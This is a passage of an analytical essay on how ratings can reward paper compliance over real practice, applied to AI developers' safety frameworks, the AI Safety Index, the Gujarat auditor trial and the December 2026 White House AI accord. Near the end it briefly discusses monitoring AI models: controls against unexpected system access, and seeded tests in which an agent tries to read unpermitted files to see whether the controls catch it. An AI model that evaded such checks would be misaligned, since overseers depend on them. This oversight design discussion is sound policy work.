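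The competition argument is reasonable for a single company, but less so as more companies adopt it. If each developer's safeguards depend on what the others do, each can use the others to justify weaker safeguards, and the least careful developer sets the standard. Reviewers made this point about the industry as a whole. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further and accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is his reading of the new conditions, and the companies would presumably dispute it.

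Judged only by decoupling, dropping the pledge is an improvement, because it narrows the gap between what a company says and what it does. If a company would never have paused while its competitors kept going, its old policy was a promise it didn't intend to keep, and the new one describes more accurately what it will do.

But a promise can be useful even if it isn't kept. Campaigners could hold banks to the Equator Principles because the banks had signed them, and an employee who wants to delay a model has a stronger case if the company has published a commitment to do so. Nobody knows whether the old pledges would have held, because the companies revised them before anyone could see them tested. If they would have held, the revisions weakened practice as well as the documents, and the two would still match, but at a lower standard.

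The law may have encouraged some of this. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. The law can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI revised its framework months before California passed SB 53.

The grades barely reflected the retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B-, the highest in that domain. Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The panel seems to have valued a more detailed document at least as much as the promise removed from it.

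### Other promises, and what companies disclose

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House, beginning in 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the files needed to run a copy of the model). The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and scored the companies on their public disclosures about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

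A company that scored zero here may still protect its weights, because developers have good reasons not to publish the details of their security and the researchers could credit only what they could see. The study shows that the public often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments, not that the company has broken them. The White House's newer accord does at least call for outside auditors.

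The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked disclosure over a longer period. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, so the rise between them is reasonably good evidence that companies disclosed more. However, some of the companies were different in 2024, and companies began preparing reports for the researchers, who had previously searched for the information themselves.

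The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret. The researchers had changed nearly all the indicators, and fewer companies wrote their own reports, which tends to lower scores. Developers may well have become more secretive as competition grew, but averages based on different indicators can't establish that.

Even the 2024 rise in scores reflected more disclosure, which is what the index is designed to measure. A company could have earned all of its extra points by describing things it had done for years.

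### Decisions that cost something

A change of practice is easier to believe when the company gives something up for it, since a company that only wanted to look principled could find a less expensive way. The clearest cases come from Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Anthropic objected to the model's possible use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

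That episode also shows how little a developer may know about its own practice. Reports later linked Anthropic's model to an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If the company can't find out how its model was used, a reviewer relying on public documents is unlikely to.

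Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

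A six-week delay is a meaningful sacrifice when competitors are close behind, although it may not improve safety much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started sooner. Still, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause some months before it chose to wait, so this is closer to a company acting without a policy that required it than to one failing to follow its policy.

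No source links the delay to a scorecard, and the incentive would have been weak. The first edition of the Index had an indicator for conditional pauses, but the July 2026 edition has no indicator that a six-week delay would clearly satisfy, so the delay may not raise Anthropic's next grade.

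## What makes a rating harder to satisfy on paper?

A rater can change which kind of work earns points, even though it can't make Tarn's managers care about whistleblowers or emissions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Tarn has a fixed number of working weeks to spend on a rating with two criteria. The paper criterion is whether the company has the right policies, and the performance criterion is a measured result. A week of drafting policies adds 3 points to the paper criterion and none to the performance criterion. A week of work on real practice adds 2 points to the performance criterion and 1 to the paper criterion, since people who run a hotline document some of their work as they go.

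If the paper criterion has weight *w*, each week adds this much to the rating:

drafting = 3w

practice = w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w

| Weight on paper | Weight on performance | A week of drafting | A week of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

A company that cares only about its score will draft policies if the rating gives 70% of the weight to policies and 30% to practice, and will work on its practice if the split is 40/60. It switches when the weights are equal. Real companies would switch more gradually, because a tenth policy adds less to the score than the first and most managers have some reason of their own to run things properly.

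Checking can have the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose the rater keeps the weights at 70/30 but checks each policy with probability *q* and gives zero for any policy with no practice behind it. Drafting now earns 2.1(1 − *q*) points on average, which is less than the 1.3 for practice once *q* exceeds about 0.38. If the penalty for an empty policy were a score of −2.1 instead of zero, the rater would need to check only about one policy in five.

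This assumes that checks are accurate. If inspectors can't tell whether a hotline gets no calls because employees won't use it or because they have nothing to report, even checking every company every year might not change companies' incentive to comply only on paper.

### Incentives for work that nobody measures

Economists have studied a similar problem in employee pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) offered an explanation of why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who would respond strongly to incentive pay. Most jobs include several tasks, and pay that depends on the measurable ones draws effort away from the others. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching other things the test doesn't measure. A school that values these as well as test scores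 may do better to pay a fixed salary.

This is an argument for raters sometimes dropping a criterion. If whistleblower policies earned no points, Tarn's lawyer would have no reason to spend a weekend writing one. But the rater's scores would also no longer identify companies that have no policy. And a plain salary works for teachers because most of them will teach reasonably well without a bonus, whereas Tarn may not run its hotline reasonably well without earning points for it.

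Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, are more hopeful about scoring. They imagine a teacher who wants students to study but sees only their test and homework marks. A unit of effort spent cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and a unit spent studying adds 2 to each. Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster than studying does, but if the final grade is the average of the two marks, a unit of studying adds 2 points to it and a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5.

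Whether a rating can encourage real work depends on how much effort it takes to imitate that work. To get the marks that an hour of study brings, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which together take longer than studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some weighting of the marks will get students to study if and only if the imitation takes at least as long as the real work. A more complex formula won't help, as long as better marks never lower the grade, because if any such formula works, a weighted sum also works.

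Tarn has less reason to put in real practice if it can also fake the performance criterion, for example by selling its dirtiest plant. Suppose a week spent arranging such sales adds 4 points to that criterion. Tarn can then match the gains from a week of real practice with a third of a week of drafting and half a week of selling, so no choice of weights makes practice the best use of its time. If a week of selling adds only 2.5 points, matching those gains takes more than a week. Practice then raises Tarn's rating most, but only while the paper criterion has between a third and a half of the weight. Below a third, selling plants raises it most. A rater who can't stop companies from faking a result may therefore be better off keeping some weight on the paper criterion.

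No rater knows these exchange rates, and companies don't calculate as carefully as the students in the example. The models are more useful for showing that a rater should try to change how much effort it takes to fake each criterion.

### Figures that are expensive to fake

Performance data makes a rating harder to satisfy on paper only if the company can't easily make up the data. Medicare made nurse staffing harder to fake when it replaced nursing homes' own reports with payroll records. A rater could similarly check Tarn's whistleblower line by asking for the hotline firm's invoices and call log instead of Tarn's own count. Tarn would need the firm's help to falsify them, though the firm might give it because it wants to keep Tarn as a client.

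Some results also arrive too late to be useful, and a rater who waits for them will often end up scoring the previous management. By the time a better manager affects Tarn's staff turnover, a new competitor in the same town could have changed the figure more than the manager did.

### Regulators and customers who keep watching

Inspections can reveal an empty policy long before its results do. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful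 but can't replace traditional enforcement.

The finding about threats doesn't fit the small model, in which a bigger penalty always helps. One explanation is that a facility that commits under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and signing achieves that, whereas routine surveillance continues after the signature. The facilities that needed threatening may also have been less willing from the start, in which case the threat did no harm.

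Companies with poor compliance records make the least reliable promises, and they also have the most to gain from a rating that awards points for promises. A rater could account for this by giving companies with recent violations less credit for new policies, though those companies would probably object that the violations are in the past.

Customers can do some of the monitoring. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China. The firms chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. A rater who gives points for the certificate would give all of these firms the same points, however fully they complied.

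### The auditors of Gujarat

Inspectors also need a reason to tell the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, with readings from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As a safeguard, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

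Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to operate under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

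Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it, but repeat readings showed that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The false readings were therefore not just the work of a few bad firms. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and reported it accurately when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant.

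The plants under the new rules then cut their emissions, mainly by releasing cleaner waste water. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the plants under the old rules. This difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants that stayed under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. They saw no sign that those readings were wrong.

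The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction seems to have come from plants far above the limit, where the regulator imposes its harshest penalties. A rating that recorded only whether a plant complied would have missed most of the improvement.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a flat fee doesn't stop them from choosing a lenient one, and without repeat readings, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor extra.

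The regulator could also act on an honest report. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off. A bad grade is a much milder penalty, so honest audits might reduce pollution less if the only consequence were a lower rating. But the trial is directly relevant to a rater who gives points for outside certificates because, as Duflo and colleagues note, companies with an ISO 14001 certificate usually choose and pay their auditors too.

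### Secret criteria and moving targets

A rater could also keep its criteria secret so that companies can't draft policies to fit them. Kleinberg and Raghavan report that people generally don't consider this a robust solution, because information leaks out as people observe the decisions and because secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In corporate ratings, those insiders would include consultants who have seen many clients' scores. The company that lost points because it had never written that it had no toxic waste would be even worse off if it couldn't find out that the rater required a written statement.

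Keeping the criteria secret also deprives managers of guidance. A manager who sincerely wants a better whistleblower system can learn from a published list of what good ones include. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of model to people who don't fully understand the scoring rule, or how their efforts affect what it measures. This seems closer to the position of managers who complain that the same answers earned different marks in different years, and who often respond by guessing, which doesn't improve anything.

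Changing the criteria from time to time is easier to justify, because a criterion becomes less informative to a rater once every company has had years to satisfy it. But changes make scores hard to compare over time, as they have with the AI scorecards. They are also unfair to a company that spent a year building what last year's criterion required.

As a compromise, a rater could publish every criterion but require companies to send evidence on only a few, picked at random each year. Tarn's lawyer would then know that a hotline counts but not whether the company would have to produce the call log that year. Exams work similarly, since students know the syllabus but not the questions. The auditors in Gujarat knew which pollutants counted and that someone would repeat one reading in five, but they didn't know which one. Fresh questions would have a further advantage in tests of AI models,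 because a developer can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet.

### When strict rules miss the goal

Most of these measures make a rating stricter, which has a drawback. In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that the rules most likely to secure compliance can be the least likely to achieve the goal. Wijen calls a field opaque when it is hard to see what companies do, to know what causes what, and to measure results. Standard setters in such a field have good reason to fear that companies will only pretend to comply, so they write detailed, uniform rules and promote a single set of best practices. This makes companies comply, but it also stops them from adapting to local conditions or finding a better method.

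Many sustainability standards ban child labour outright. Wijen quotes critics of Fairtrade who reported that, according to many small farmers, enforcing the ban could lower a family's income and therefore the children's chances of going to school. In a very poor region, children might benefit more from a rule that limited their working hours and required the employer to provide schooling. But compliance with that rule is easier to fake, because an inspector can see fairly easily whether a child is working on a farm, while checking how many hours she worked last month is much harder.

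Something similar could happen at Tarn. If a rater required a telephone line run by an outside firm, head office might install one at the plant where the retired foreman handles complaints and tell him to stop handling them. The plant would comply fully, but the machine operators might stop complaining because they don't know who answers the phone.

Wijen suggests three ways standard-setters can reduce the problem: study a rule's side effects before adopting it, select and train members who share the standard's goals, and combine a few universal principles with variants for different settings. Raters can use only some of this advice, because they generally don't choose the companies they rate. But they can vary criteria by industry, and Sustainalytics, for example, already gives different companies different criteria and weights.

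The argument is theoretical, and its Fairtrade examples come from critics. Wijen also expects the conflict to be weaker in transparent fields such as athletics, where strict drug tests need not undermine fair play. Factory emissions are more transparent in this sense than whistleblowing. The trial in Gujarat measured emissions more strictly without adding rules about how plants should reduce them, although the regulator had separately ordered more than 40% of the plants to install equipment the year before.

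A rater could therefore be strict about evidence and flexible about methods. It could require Tarn to show that employees' complaints lead to action, and accept the foreman's notebook as readily as a hotline firm's log. This takes judgement, so companies will dispute the scores more than they would a yes-or-no mark. Outsiders will also find the scores harder to check, which is already a weakness of the AI Safety Index.

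### Harms too rare to count

Ratings of AI developers can't rely much on performance data about the most severe harms, because those harms are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The probability that each has a clean record after five years is

careless: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

careful: 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

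A rater who looked only at the record would almost always give both developers full marks, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. More years of data would help, but only after some catastrophes had happened.

Raters can use smaller incidents and model tests instead. But a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so good monitoring can make it look worse, just as a working hotline would at Tarn. And a model may score well on a test because it was trained on the questions.

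The remaining option is to inspect what developers do, which does not require waiting for a catastrophe. An inspector could check whether a dangerous-capability test finished before the company decided to release the model, whether the executive responsible for risk has ever delayed a launch, and whether anyone reads the alerts from internal monitoring.

The small model gives a rough estimate of how much checking this would take. If every indicator within a domain of the AI Safety Index had equal weight, preparedness and disclosure would make up 83% of the score. If documents alone could satisfy all of those indicators, the rater would have to check about 53% of that share before changing practice became more worthwhile for a company than drafting documents. The true figure should be lower, since many of the preparedness indicators require a developer to run or build something. But the institute's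 staff can't verify what companies report, so the current rate of checking is close to zero.

Some of the Gujarat design would carry over to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign them auditors from an approved list. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a dangerous-capability test is much like repeating a pollution reading, provided the second team gets the same access to the model.

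Judgements are harder to repeat than measurements. No instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest teams might disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for predicting what the second team will think. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that may suit AI better. Whoever is in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, an inspector could have an AI agent try to open files it has no permission to read, in a setting where this does no harm, and see whether the developer's controls catch it and whether the auditor reports a failure. This would test the practice without specifying how the developer must do it.

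There may also be too few auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them have worked for the developers or taken their money, which is why the AI Safety Index now includes questions for companies about their ties to outside testers. Random assignment doesn't achieve much if there are only a few auditors to choose from and most of them used to work for the company.

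Wijen's warning applies here because models change within months. A rule that requires every developer to run a particular test could keep staff running it long after it stopped measuring anything useful.

### The White House accord

The US government has also begun to rely on auditors. On December 3, 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed the administration's AI accord. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until December 31 to set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor". By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls to keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards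 for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Almost all of these commitments are preparedness criteria, which a company can meet by naming some staff, signing a contract, publishing an announcement and holding a meeting. That isn't necessarily a fault, because four weeks is too short to show much else, and a developer needs an auditor before it can have a good audit. What the auditors do from February onwards matters more.

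The auditors are due a month before the standards, so in January they may have little to audit against. They could use the time to learn how each company's systems work. But they could also end up helping to write the standards and later judging their own advice, a conflict of interest like the one SaferAI has with G42.

The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as under the old system in Gujarat. The terms Reuters reported don't specify who will pay the auditors, who will see their findings, or whether anyone will repeat their work. The companies and the task force may settle some of this in January.

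Concern for its reputation probably discourages a respected audit firm from favoring a client, as supporters of the accord could argue, but evidence from credit ratings suggests that this isn't enough. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

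It is also unclear what would happen after a bad audit. Semafor, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head the task force, and these leaders have some authority of their own. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might face some legal risk. But a company that honestly reported weak controls would not be deceiving anyone. The regulator in Gujarat, by contrast, could cut off a plant's electricity.

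The government could borrow from Gujarat without making the accord binding. The six companies could agree to pay equal shares into a fund, let the task force assign the auditors, allow a second auditor to repeat some tests without warning, and publish the main findings. A scorecard could then give points for what an auditor found. If it gives points merely for having an auditor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI could all gain from contracts signed in December, before any auditor has tested anything.
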